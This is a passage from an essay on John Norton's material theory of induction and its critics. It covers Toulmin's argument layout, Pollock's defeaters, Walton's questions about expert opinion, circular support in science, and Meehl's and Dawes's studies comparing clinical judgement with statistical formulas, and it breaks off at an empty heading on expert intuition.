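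Magnus thinks the choice between premises and rules matters less than either side supposes. Every argument needs some rules. Lewis Carroll illustrated this with a story about a tortoise who accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but won't accept Q without a further premise saying that it follows, and then another saying that it follows from all of those, and so on forever. But people can choose how much to put into premises and how much into rules. Instead of adding a premise about elements, a chemist could adopt the rule "From the melting point of one sample of an element, infer the melting point of all samples." The rule leads to the same conclusions as the premise, with the same risk of error.

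Magnus therefore accuses Norton of confusing whether good inferences depend on local facts with whether those facts should serve as premises or as rules. The chemist's rule is as local as Norton requires, since it applies only to elements. Norton prefers to put the risk in a factual claim because people know how to investigate facts. Magnus replies that this assumes scientists judge explicit claims better than they judge rules, and knows of no evidence that they do. Magnus seems to be right, at least about local rules, because a chemist can investigate the rule about elements by melting more of them. Rules become hard to assess when they cover every subject.

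A deductivist and Norton would look up the same chemistry for bismuth. They disagree about whether an argument can be good as it stands when everyone knows that arguments of its kind sometimes fail. Norton thinks it can, and the coin tosses are a strong reason to agree with him.

### Toulmin's layout

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that sorting arguments into premises and conclusions hid how people defend their claims in practice. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he took the courts as a model instead.

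Toulmin's main example is the claim that Harry is a British subject, on the grounds that he was born in Bermuda. Someone who asks what Bermuda has to do with it is asking for the warrant, which is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. If they also doubt the warrant, they are asking for its backing, which here is the relevant laws. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant wouldn't apply, for example that both of Harry's parents were foreigners. Because there may be a rebuttal, a careful speaker says that Harry is "presumably" British.

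The bismuth argument fits Toulmin's layout. The warrant is that samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, the backing is what chemists have learned about elements, and the rebuttal is that bismuth might have several forms, as sulphur does. This is very close to Norton's account, except that Toulmin's warrant is something a person can state when challenged, while on Norton's theory the fact about elements makes the inference good even if nobody has thought of it.

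Toulmin held that arguments have the same layout in every field but that the standards for judging them depend on the field. He drew a similar distinction for words like "cannot". The word has the same force, ruling something out, whether people say that you cannot get ten thousand people into the town hall or that you cannot call a fox's brush a tail. But you would check the first claim by measuring the hall and the second by asking people who hunt. Similarly, a lawyer backs a warrant with statutes and a chemist backs one with experiments, and Toulmin thought that formal logic could not supply a single standard for both.

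Toulmin never made very clear what counts as a field, and some fields have bad standards. The diviners who read the entrails of sacrificed animals in ancient Rome were trained specialists with established rules, so they could have produced a warrant and backing for many of their predictions. Norton uses entrail reading as an example of a method that fails however expertly people follow it, because the facts don't support such predictions, "except perhaps for the health of the flock". Criticising the diviners requires some standard besides their own. Norton can appeal to the facts about entrails, but it is less obvious what Toulmin could appeal to.

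### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Toulmin's rebuttals cover several kinds of objection. The philosopher John Pollock sorted defeaters into two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds support the conclusion in this case, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to think that it is red. If someone reliable has seen it in daylight and says that it is white, that is a rebutting defeater. Red lamps shining on the object would be an undercutting defeater, because it might still be red but would look red whatever its colour.

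Suppose a chemist melts a sample and concludes that bismuth melts at 271°C. Another laboratory's reading of 260°C would rebut the conclusion. Evidence that the chemist's thermometer was unreliable would undercut the argument without suggesting a different temperature. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, so if a colleague had repaired the thermometer that morning, the original argument is as good as before. In deduction, by contrast, adding a premise to a valid argument can never make it invalid.

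Pollock's two definitions apply in every subject, but it usually takes knowledge of the subject to recognise a defeater. The news that the sample contained some lead would worry only someone who knew that a mixture of metals can melt at a very different temperature from any of them. (Wood's metal, which is half bismuth, melts at about 70°C, so a spoon made of it will melt in a cup of hot tea.)

Pollock also had to deal with the grue problem, so he allowed observed cases to support a generalisation by default only when the properties involved were "projectible", or fit to generalise about. He had no complete account of which properties those are.

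### Questions to ask about an expert's opinion

Douglas Walton, a Canadian argumentation theorist, collected dozens of common patterns of argument and gave each a list of critical questions that help people look for defeaters. According to his scheme for expert opinion, if an expert says that a claim within their subject is true, it is reasonable to accept the claim for now.

Suppose that the organisers of a village boat race want to let two hundred people watch from an old timber footbridge. A structural engineer says that the bridge will hold them, and the organisers conclude that it will. Walton's six questions, fitted to this case, are:

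1. How credible is the engineer as an expert?
2. Is the engineer an expert on this sort of bridge?
3. What exactly did the engineer say, and does it imply that the bridge will hold this crowd?
4. Is the engineer personally trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. What evidence did the engineer rely on?

An organiser who knows no engineering can make many of these checks. A professional register will show whether the engineer is qualified. Anyone can find out who paid for the opinion, whether the engineer visited the bridge or worked from photographs, and what a second engineer thinks. These checks could expose an impostor, a conflict of interest or a misquotation.

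However, only question 4 can be answered almost entirely without domain knowledge. On question 2, whether experience with steel bridges is enough depends on how timber rots. On question 5, if the second engineer disagrees with the first, the organiser can see that they disagree but can't tell who is right. On question 6, the organiser can find out that the engineer drilled into two of the beams but can't judge whether two were enough.

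Question 3 can be the hardest to answer, even though it seems to require only careful reading. The engineer may have calculated only the weight that the bridge can bear when everyone stands still. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed from side to side as crowds walked across it. It was easily strong enough to carry them, but the design codes of the time did not cover this kind of swaying. Its designers would probably have given a reassuring answer to each of Walton's questions.

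Walton also considered who bears the burden of proof once someone questions an argument. If an organiser asks what evidence the engineer has, the argument is suspended until someone answers. But a critic who questions the engineer's honesty should have some reason to, since otherwise anybody could block any expert's opinion by hinting at bias. Such rules help people run a discussion, whatever makes the expert's inference good.

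### Whether a simple schema can hold by default

Walton's schemes each describe a fairly specific situation. Baker defends default status for a much less specific schema, "All observed F's have been G, therefore the next observed F will be G." The usual remedy for counterexamples is to add one condition after another, which Norton calls a "death spiral".

Baker (2020), in *Schemas for induction*, avoids the spiral by leaving the schema unchanged and accepting that it has exceptions. The generalization that lightning strikes the tallest object is worth knowing even though it sometimes isn't true. Baker thinks the schema likewise entitles people to draw its conclusion until they have a reason not to, as they would with wax. Baker adds that a schema with exceptions can still help explain how a piece of inductive reasoning works.

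One of Norton's two replies is that a default has to be right most of the time. Lightning usually strikes the tallest object, but the schema usually fails if any terms can replace F and G. It seems reliable only because philosophers use what they already know to choose examples such as green emeralds, as Curie did with her crystals.

The schema can also fail with terms less strange than "grue". A woman of forty has been younger than forty-one on every birthday so far. By the schema, she will be younger than forty-one on her next birthday too, but that is the day she turns forty-one.

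Baker could answer that people don't choose their terms at random. If we count only the generalisations they are seriously tempted to make, the schema might be right quite often. It would then be a useful habit for someone who, like most children, has learned a good vocabulary from other people without learning the facts behind it. But it would be useful because of the work that went into the vocabulary, which is Norton's point.

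Norton also replies that nothing justifies the default. Like any inference that goes beyond its premises, the step from "some" to "all" depends on what the world is like, and Norton sees no reason to expect it to succeed for F's and G's in general.

This reply is harder to answer. Some defaults are justified even though they are usually wrong. People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, though most of the guns they pick up are not, because treating a loaded gun as unloaded could kill someone. But that danger is a reason to act as if the gun were loaded, and it doesn't make the gun more likely to be loaded. Baker needs a default that supports belief, so the schema would have to be right fairly often.

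### Bartha's partly formal account of analogy

Bartha also wants to keep general forms and use knowledge of the subject to complete them. For any analogy between a familiar case and a new one, Bartha asks how the feature to be inferred is connected, in the familiar case, with the features the two cases share, and whether any known difference would prevent the same connection from holding in the new case. These questions are general, but answering them requires knowledge of both cases.

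Bartha gives an example from pharmacology. In the 1930s Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs that he hoped would relieve muscle spasms. One of them, now known as pethidine or meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Morphine also relieves pain, and the new drug's chemical structure was somewhat similar, so Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain too. Tests on animals and then people showed that it did. On Bartha's account, the guess was plausible enough to be worth testing because morphine's structure was probably responsible for both of its effects, and Schaumann knew of no difference between the drugs that ruled out a similar connection in the new one.

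Bartha objected that scientists often cannot name the fact behind an analogy. This did not trouble Norton, who replied that physicists assume even very large vector spaces have a basis, many without knowing that this depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory. Bartha also raised cases in which nobody has independent evidence for the fact, or it is too vague to support a conclusion. Norton considers an analogy a fallacy if the supposed fact behind it is false or too vague.

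Norton agrees with almost everything else in Bartha's paper. He thinks a partly formal account could be quite useful to working scientists, and he accepts that schemas of limited scope can be steps in justifying an analogy, provided that a fact about the case justifies using them.

On Norton's theory, Schaumann's analogy was warranted because the two drugs act on the body in the same way, although nobody knew how until researchers identified opioid receptors in the 1970s. Stoney's analogy between hydrogen and a violin string was, on the same theory, a fallacy. Neither man could tell at the time which kind of analogy he had made. Bartha's questions would probably have led both of them to conclude, correctly, that the idea was worth testing.

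## Whether facts can warrant inferences without a regress or a hidden rule

Schaumann and Stoney did not know the facts that, on Norton's theory, made one of their analogies good and the other bad. To find out whether an inference is good, someone has to establish the fact that warrants it. That usually takes another non-deductive inference, which needs its own warranting fact. Critics suspect that this goes on forever, or that Norton can stop it only by relying on a general rule. Either would be a serious problem for a theory meant to replace rules with facts.

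### What supports the warranting facts

Norton answered the first suspicion in 2003 by comparing the justification of rules with the justification of facts. Someone who defends a rule must appeal to another rule or argue in a circle. They might defend enumerative induction as the best explanation of its own past success, then defend inference to the best explanation by the severe tests it has passed, and then need another rule to justify relying on severe tests. Norton finds that philosophers run out of rules after a few such steps, and that nobody knows how to continue forever.

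Norton points out that when we ask what supports a fact, each answer is ordinary science. For example, chemists expect all samples of bismuth to melt at the same temperature because samples of an element are generally alike. They believe this because an element consists of atoms of one type, usually arranged in the same way, and a great many experiments support that.

The answers also spread out quickly. Engineers reject designs for perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved. In the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave a popular lecture on the evidence for this, which covered falling weights, springs, steam engines, burning fuel and batteries. In every case, as Norton recounts, a capacity for work lost in one form reappeared in another. Separate experiments supported each case, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work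 produces. Tracing the evidence for energy conservation therefore involves much of nineteenth-century physics within a few steps.

Still, a chain of sensible steps may never end. In 2003 Norton suggested that it might end in "brute facts of experience" but left the details open.

Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, argued that it could not end there. Kelly took Norton to hold that anyone who learns something by induction must already know the warranting fact. Just before someone gains their first piece of inductive knowledge, they know only what they have observed, what follows from it deductively, and whatever people can know without experience. On this view, they need to know a warranting fact to go further. But people learned all of Norton's examples of warranting facts partly by induction, so this person would need some inductive knowledge before acquiring any.

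Norton had said that even "the ball is red" involves general knowledge, since it groups the ball with other red things. Kelly replied that the ability to sort red things from others is different from knowing that a generalisation is true. A toddler can sort red balls from blue ones without knowing any law about either.

Norton first answered that there was probably never such a moment. Kelly had joked that the problem was like the chicken and the egg, and Norton accepted the comparison, replying that if we trace chickens and eggs back far enough, we reach ancestors that are not clearly either. He later regretted speculating about early humans. His answer doesn't remove the difficulty anyway, because we can ask what a body of observations supports even if nobody ever knew only those observations.

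Norton's better reply is that a reasoner can adopt the missing generalisation as a hypothesis, use it, and look for independent support afterwards. This explains how induction can start, which Kelly thought impossible on Norton's theory. But finding that support takes further inferences, which need their own warranting facts, so whether the hypothesis becomes knowledge depends on how the whole body of evidence fits together.

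Schurz and Thorn object that the warranting facts must become more and more general. The claim about bismuth would depend on a claim about elements, that claim on one about all substances, and that one on the uniformity of nature, which only itself could support. Norton replies that they constructed this chain themselves and that scientists' evidence isn't structured this way. He seems to be right. The evidence that an element's atoms are alike includes the light from particular gases and X-ray pictures of particular crystals. Interpreting it takes theories of light and electrons, which are no closer to "nature is uniform" than the claim about elements was.

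But if the chain of support neither goes on forever nor stops, it must sometimes come back to where it started. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, accepts that such circles are inevitable, some small and some very large.

### What is true and what anyone knows

Skeels argues that Norton conflates two theories. In the fact version, an inference is good if the warranting fact is true, whether or not anyone knows it. This stops the regress, since a fact, unlike a belief, needs no justification, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to draw the inference. In the knowledge version, the reasoner must know the fact, so Kelly's problem returns. Skeels argues that appealing to the support the reasoner's beliefs give one another doesn't solve it, because that support is itself inductive.

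Norton replies that he has a single theory of both what makes an inference good and how a person can know that it is good. An inference is good if a true fact warrants it, and a person can know that it is good by establishing that fact. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that he easily avoids the regress only on the question of which inferences are good. To show that people can know which ones are good, he still needs an account of how facts support one another.

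In *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher Job de Grefte suspected that even the easy victory comes from externalism about knowledge rather than from anything original to Norton's theory. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. If reliability is enough, people whose inferences are reliable have justified beliefs about the future, even if they cannot show that their inferences are reliable.

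Norton answered that the problem he dissolves is about which propositions support which, not about belief. De Grefte replied in a 2025 symposium on Norton's second book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, that there is also a problem of induction about belief. Norton said he was unsure and was relieved to leave the matter to de Grefte. Much of this disagreement is about what to call "the problem of induction". Norton can limit his subject to propositions, but a theory of how they support each other does not by itself tell people when they are entitled to believe a prediction.

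### Stones in an arch

Norton thinks that the facts of a mature science support one another like the stones of an arch. The two sides of an arch lean on each other and neither would stand alone, whereas each layer of a tower rests on the one below. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference (Reply by the Author)*, Norton's reply in a 2026 symposium, explains the comparison. Some evidence forms the ground. Given that evidence, a fact A warrants an inference to B, and B warrants an inference to A.

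Astronomers have only a finite number of observations of Venus, and infinitely many curves pass through them. Newton's inverse square law gives astronomers a reason to choose an ellipse. Newton in turn deduced the law from ellipses that keep their position in space.

Radiocarbon dating is another of Norton's examples. Living things take in carbon from the air, including a little radioactive carbon-14, and after they die half of the remaining carbon-14 decays about every 5,730 years. A laboratory can estimate the age of wood from the amount left, if the air contained the usual proportion of carbon-14 when the tree was alive. In the late 1940s Willard Libby and colleagues in Chicago tested the method on wood from Egyptian tombs that historians had already dated, and the two sets of dates agreed fairly well. The historical dates supported the radiocarbon method, which archaeologists then used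 to check historical dates.

A calculation shows why this need not be cheating. Suppose that the historians' date and the laboratory's each have an even chance of being right, independently of the other. If both are right, they agree. If at least one is wrong, let the chance that they agree anyway be 5 per cent. Once they have agreed, the probability that the historians are right is

(0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05) / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91

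and it is the same for the laboratory. Each has gone from 0.5 to 0.91 with the other's help. But they can gain only once from the same agreement. It would be a mistake to take the historians' new figure of 0.91 and use it to raise the laboratory's again. The gain also depends on agreement being unlikely when one of them is wrong. If the historians had adjusted their date after seeing the laboratory's result, the two would have agreed in any case, and the agreement would have been worthless.

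Radiocarbon and historical dates supported each other, but people could still find a mistake. Radiocarbon dates for the oldest Egyptian objects were several centuries later than the historians' dates. Tree rings, which can be dated by counting, later showed that the historians' dates were more accurate and that the proportion of carbon-14 in the air had varied.

### Harmless and harmful circles

Norton recognises that a circle can do harm by leading to a contradiction or by leaving the answer undetermined. Riddles about ages illustrate this. If Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Ann, there is a contradiction. If Ann is two years older than Bob and Bob is two years younger than Ann, they could be almost any age. But if Ann is twice as old as Bob and Bob is twenty years younger than Ann, then Bob is twenty and Ann is forty, even though each age is given in terms of the other.

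Rules that justify themselves fail in the second way, because bad rules can justify themselves as easily as good ones. The philosopher Igor Douven imagined scientists who always infer the worst explanation of their evidence. Their theories usually fail. The worst explanation of these failures is that their rule is reliable, so the rule leads them to conclude that it is reliable.

Julien Tricard, another contributor to the 2025 symposium, thought that circles of facts might also be vicious. According to Tricard, a proposition can support another only if it already has support itself, and in a circle no proposition has support first. Tricard made this point in terms of grounding, the metaphysical relation in which one thing holds in virtue of another. Norton replied that he has considerable confidence in the material theory but not in the metaphysics of grounding.

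This reply dismisses the worry too quickly, because the worry doesn't depend on metaphysics. Two suspects who give each other an alibi have not cleared themselves. A better reply is that a circle can add to support its members already have from elsewhere, much as an arch still rests on the ground. The suspects may have only each other's word, but historians had lists of Egyptian kings, and physicists had measured the decay of carbon-14, before anyone compared the results.

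Tricard also asked how finitely many observations could support laws that apply to all places and times, and suggested that this requires a further principle of unlimited scope. Norton again proposes a provisional hypothesis, which other parts of the science later support. But many of those parts are also laws of unlimited scope, and all of them ultimately rest on finitely many observations.

A question from Raphael Scholl in the 2026 symposium sharpens this difficulty. In some of Norton's arches, each of two claims, A and B, follows deductively from the evidence together with the other claim. Scholl was uneasy that two deductions should add up to an induction. Norton had once felt the same, but he points out that the step from the evidence alone to A and B is still inductive, since the evidence doesn't guarantee them.

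On Norton's own theory, that step needs a warranting fact. It can hardly be A or B, since the step is meant to establish them. Norton notes that each has other support. In the case of gravity, Kepler's study of the planets supports the ellipses, and Kepler's law connecting the size of an orbit with the time it takes supports the inverse square law. But that only makes the structure larger, and the same question arises for the larger one. Believers in rules can answer that a large body of claims is probably true if the claims support one another and fit the evidence. Norton either relies on this principle, and so has a universal rule after all, or has yet to say what warrants the step.

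Such a principle would be useless if two contradictory sciences could satisfy it equally well, which Norton calls "inductive anarchy". He argues that a tie wouldn't last, because the new facts of a science with even a slight advantage can warrant more inferences, while its rival weakens. In the 1950s, for instance, some cosmologists thought that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state, and others that it had always looked much the same. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint microwaves coming from every direction, which a hot early universe would have left behind. Cosmologists could then use this radiation to work out how hot the universe had been at earlier times, and the rival theory soon lost most of its supporters.

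The same process could strengthen a mistaken theory that happened to get ahead early. Norton's cases come mainly from sciences that succeeded, so they aren't a good guide to how often this happens.

### How anyone could check the whole structure

In the 2026 symposium, Agnes Bolinska asked Norton what the large-scale structure of inductive inference is. Norton answered that it is a tangled network, no two parts of which need be alike, and agreed that this falls short of what readers might expect. He envies geometers, who can use a single proof to answer anyone who claims to have squared the circle. Biologists have no such proof against creationists and must go through the evidence piece by piece, which may take them from fossils to radioactive dating and on to cosmology.

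Scholl wanted more assurance that the circles in a mature science are benign, and noted that no individual could check them all. Norton replied that scientists check them collectively and have a strong motive to, since anyone who found an unsupported element in a mature science might become the next Einstein. If a science has survived this scrutiny for a long time, he argues, it probably has no such element.

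This is a reasonable inference, and by Norton's standards it relies on the fact that many scientists are able and eager to find mistakes. A theory's survival gives it much less support where few people can examine the evidence, or where critics have more to lose than to gain.

### Fields that have no network yet

Norton accepts that inferences in a new science may be only partly justified, because some hypotheses have no support yet. *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* (Reiss 2019) describes the resulting dilemma with an example from economics. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Clair Mitchell published a large study of business cycles that tried to do without economic theory. Tjalling Koopmans objected that without a theory they could not choose what to measure, draw conclusions for policy or test a hypothesis properly. But economists had no generally accepted theory, so critics could reject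 any conclusion that relied on a theory.

Kelly cites the philosopher Marc Lange, who collected examples from astronomy and macroecology, the study of large-scale patterns in the living world. Lange concluded that scientists with almost no theory to guide them were still right to expect the patterns they saw to continue. If so, perhaps something more general than domain knowledge entitled them to expect it. Norton could say that facts the scientists didn't know warranted their inferences, or that they knew more relevant facts than Lange allows. In 1903 the chemistry of radium was new, but Curie could rely on a century of crystallography.

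A young field can often use facts from an older neighbouring field in this way. Where it cannot, its conclusions remain provisional, as Copernicus's distance for Venus did. More results that agree add little support if they all depend on the same hypothesis, for the same reason that agreement with an adjusted historical date would be worthless. One result that doesn't depend on that hypothesis can add more support than all the others, as with the tree rings, which did not depend on the amount of carbon-14 in the air.

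### Whether licensing an inference takes a rule

Even if every warranting fact had perfect support, a critic could ask how a fact can warrant anything. Kevin Davey complained that Norton gives no positive account of what it is for a fact to license an inference. Norton replied that there is nothing to add, because facts license inferences through the meaning of the sentences that express them. In "If the pipes freeze, they will burst", the word "if" licenses the inference from freezing to bursting. The word "generally" does the same, less securely, in the principle about crystals that warranted Curie's inference.

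Molly Kao added an example from physics in 2026. If light is purely an electromagnetic wave, then the energy that a beam gives to each electron it knocks out of a metal depends on how intense the beam is. This conditional is a claim about nature and not a truth of logic, so some deductions depend on facts about a domain too. (Experiments showed that the energy does not depend on the intensity. Given the conditional, it follows that light is not purely an electromagnetic wave.)

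This shows that a fact can license an inference without any mystery, but it doesn't show that no rule is involved. The rule that lets us infer B from "If A then B" and A applies in every subject, and no rule is more universal than that. A similar rule seems to hold for "generally". If F's are generally G and this is an F, it is reasonable to expect that this is G, whether the F's are elements, trains or tax returns. Philosophers call this a direct inference when the generalisation is a proportion, as in "95 per cent of trains on this line are punctual, so this one probably will be".

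This inference goes beyond its premises, however, and by Norton's own argument any such inference will fail if the world is unfavourable. A strike, for example, generally delays trains that are otherwise punctual. The inference is good only if nothing relevant sets the present case apart, and a passenger needs to know something about railways to judge that.

William Peden offered Norton direct inference as a friendly supplement, along with an argument from the philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove. For any large population, in at least 98 per cent of all possible samples of a thousand members, the proportion of G's is within five percentage points of the proportion in the whole population. This follows from mathematics alone. By direct inference, the sample a person happens to have probably resembles the population.

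Norton declined to discuss the offer in detail but said he was "wary of such gifts". He has good reason to be. The mathematics also applies to samples of wax, but a thousand candles from one factory could easily be among the 2 per cent of samples that are unrepresentative. To rule this out, one has to know how the candles were chosen.

Norton's theory therefore does seem to contain a weak universal rule, that people may expect what generally happens unless the case is special. The rule doesn't determine what generally happens, which cases are special or how much confidence "generally" justifies. Norton's claim that there are no universal rules of inductive inference is too strong if it excludes even this one. But nobody could use the rule to tell the bismuth inference from the wax inference without knowing some chemistry, and that was Norton's main point.

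Davey agreed that induction depends on context but wanted a more powerful rule, inference to the best explanation, which he thought applied everywhere. Norton answered that this rule is at least as obscure as licensing, because it needs an account of both what explanation is and how explanations license inferences.

### When a believer in schemas cites the same facts

Skeels points out that someone who believes in schemas could copy Norton's answer to the regress by saying that "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's" is a good inference whenever all A's are in fact B's. A fact would then warrant each good use of the schema, and the regress would stop. Skeels doesn't recommend this view but thinks it is no worse than the version of Norton's view in which facts warrant inferences.

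Norton was delighted, and said that formal theorists who justify their schemas with material facts have become material theorists. Whether they have is a matter of definition, but Skeels has a point either way. In the fact version, the regress stops because facts need no justification, so one fact that held everywhere would stop it just as well as local facts would. Even if Norton has escaped the regress, that is no evidence that all warrants are local, and he has to argue for locality in other ways.

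The example also shows that Norton must restrict which facts can serve as warrants. If "all A's are B's" could warrant the inference to itself, every lucky guess would be a good inference. Norton requires the warranting fact to be distinct from the conclusion, which excludes the simplest cases but not a fact that contains the conclusion along with something irrelevant.

### Whether anything besides facts is needed

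Reiss agrees with Norton about schemas but thinks scientists need more than facts to make and justify inductions. He lists six other "drivers": theories, idealisations, purposes, ethical norms, methodological norms and conceptual norms.

False theories can guide inferences, as Haüy's theory of crystals did for chemists. Norton replies that facts warrant inferences, and that scientists who don't yet know the facts use hypotheses in their place. So a theory can warrant an inference only if it is true, though a false theory can still lead scientists to a good inference.

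Idealisations are harder to deal with, because scientists use them while knowing that they are false. Reiss borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman. Suppose that probation officers cite 17 of 100 people for breaking the rules. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the 17 per cent figure, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance, is

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 100) ≈ 0.038

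But an officer who has just cited one person may be more likely to cite the next. If the chance of a citation is 50 per cent after another citation and 10 per cent otherwise, the standard error is about 0.058. A researcher who assumed independence could mistake a chance difference between two groups for a real one. Reiss observes that neither assumption is exactly true, so neither is a fact that could warrant the inference.

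Norton allows an idealisation to warrant an inference as long as its falsity doesn't affect the inference. Cosmologists assume that matter is spread evenly through the universe. This is close enough to the truth for calculating how hot the universe used to be, but useless for explaining how galaxies formed, since they grew from slight unevenness. The warranting fact is then that the assumption is close enough to the truth for the particular inference. Whether the inference is good depends on the facts, even though people's purposes determine which inference they want to make. This answers the objection, though it can be very difficult to find out whether an assumption is close enough.

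The disagreement about ethics depends on what counts as an inference. Reiss, following Richard Rudner, argues that scientists deciding whether to accept a hypothesis must weigh the harm of accepting it if it is false against the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Someone deciding whether a drug is safe should consider how many patients each mistake might kill. Norton's example is the fear that the first atomic bomb would set off a chain reaction and destroy the planet. That prospect was a reason to demand very strong evidence before the test, but it didn't change how strongly the known physics supported the conclusion that this wouldn't happen. Both can be right, because Norton is talking about how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and Reiss about how much support is enough to accept it.

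Reiss makes a stronger case with methodological norms. Suppose a researcher makes 100 measurements, with a known standard deviation of 1, and gets an average of 0.2. A classical statistician asks how often chance alone would produce an average at least that far from zero. If the researcher always planned to stop at 100, the answer is about 4.6 per cent, which passes the customary 5 per cent test. But if the plan was to make another 100 measurements and test again should the first test fail, chance alone would produce a pass at one stage or the other about 8 per cent of the time. Keeping this to 5 per cent would ordinarily require a stricter test at each stage, and an average of 0.2 would fail the first one. A Bayesian ignores the plan, because it doesn't affect how probable these measurements are on each hypothesis.

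The two statisticians agree about the measurements and the plan. Norton says that further facts must justify using either method, and that perhaps neither is justified. But the two methods partly answer different questions. One question is how often a procedure would mislead people, and the other is how probable a hypothesis is. Facts can help answer each question, but they don't determine which one to ask. Reiss seems to be right that choosing between them requires a judgement about what people want from their evidence.

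Something similar happens with concepts. The nineteenth-century physician Jacob Henle held that the cause of a disease must be present in every case of it. By that standard, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, because some people with lung cancer have never smoked. Norton says scientists revise their idea of a cause as they discover more facts, and this happened in medicine. Still, Henle could not have learned from patients' records alone which idea of a cause to use.

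### Whether the theory gives any guidance

Benjamin Genta objected that countless facts might underlie an analogy and that Norton gives scientists no way to choose a good one. He also offered an analogy that he said no fact warrants, between a general besieging a city and a doctor treating a tumour. If the general can succeed by dividing the army and attacking from several sides, perhaps the doctor can divide the radiation into several weaker beams that meet at the tumour.

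Norton thinks that the analogy is weak as it stands, but that a fact could strengthen it. What matters is whether the harm to healthy tissue grows faster than the dose. Suppose that it grows with the square of the dose. Ten beams through different tissue, each with a tenth of the dose, would then do

10 × (1/10)² = 1/10

of the harm of a single beam. If harm is simply proportional to dose, ten weak beams do as much harm in total as one strong one. A doctor who knows this can test it on tissue and need not think about sieges at all.

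Norton's general advice is to "seek truths", because the more people know, the more they can infer. Genta could fairly reply that this doesn't specify which truths to seek. In the example, Norton chose the right one because he already understood what the doctor was trying to achieve. His advice is more useful for checking an inference someone has already made.

General rules might still help people find good hypotheses, as Kao suggested, even if they don't warrant them. Norton takes no position on this and says that only careful historical studies can decide it. Such studies could also test Lange's conclusion. A historian could take several sciences at an early stage, list the patterns that scientists expected to continue when they had little theory, including the forgotten failures, and count how many did continue. If scientists' expectations in many unrelated subjects succeeded far more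 often than guesses would have, some general habit of inference would deserve part of the credit that Norton gives to local facts.

A survey of this kind cannot show what warrants the step from finite evidence to a whole network of laws, because historians rely on that network to decide which expectations succeeded. Norton could settle that question in his favour only by identifying the local facts that warrant the step. His critics would have to state a general rule about mutual support under which radiocarbon dating is warranted and the two suspects' alibis are not, without using knowledge of carbon or crime.

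## How general rules and expert judgement compare in practice

Psychologists also count successes when they compare experts with general methods. They give both the same cases and see which is right more often. The results are evidence about how to judge well, but only indirect evidence about what makes an inference good.

### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on two ways of combining information about a person. A parole board, for example, knows a prisoner's age, offences and conduct in prison, and wants to predict whether the prisoner will offend again. In clinical prediction, someone considers these facts and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, a clerk enters them into a formula that researchers worked out from the records of earlier prisoners. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared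 the two, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. Formulas were still more accurate than more experienced clinicians. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although they are trained in interviewing.

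In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl sorted the same studies with a single cut-off. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were nearly tied in the other 64. The eight exceptions had no subject or type of clinician in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to information that the clinicians had and the formula lacked.

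None of these formulas is a universal rule. A parole formula is based on parole records and doesn't apply to diagnosing appendicitis. Norton could say that it works because of facts about prisoners, and that it will stop working if those facts change. The procedure of recording how earlier cases turned out, then weighing the same factors in the same way every time, does carry over from one subject to another. So the studies mostly compare two ways of using domain knowledge, and the more rule-bound way usually does at least as well.

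Meehl knew that a formula can miss something obvious. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would overrule the formula, because the broken leg is a defeater that it doesn't include. But clinicians in many of the studies were free to use information of this sort, and it seldom gave them an advantage. People who can overrule a formula whenever they like seem to make too many exceptions.

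### Choosing what to add up

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, found that a formula can predict better than human judges even when it weights every variable equally. Statisticians normally calculate how much weight each variable should have, but in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes put the variables on a common scale and added them up. In one comparison, judges used ten facts about each student to predict the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. A formula with calculated weights reached 0.57 on new students, and equal weights reached 0.60.

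Equal weights work because getting the weights wrong usually makes little difference. Suppose that two test scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and that the best formula counts the first score twice. The correlation between that formula's results and those of plain addition is

(3 + 3 × 0.5) / √(7 × 3) ≈ 0.98

so the two formulas rank people in almost the same order. Calculated weights can even do worse, since with few past cases they partly reflect luck.

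Someone still has to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. One of Dawes's formulas predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Of thirty happily married couples, only two argued more often than they made love, whereas all twelve unhappy couples did. An equally simple formula with irrelevant variables would be useless. Dawes concluded that people are good at identifying what matters but bad at combining it, so an expert should choose the variables but use simple arithmetic, not judgement, to combine them.

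### When to trust an expert's intuition

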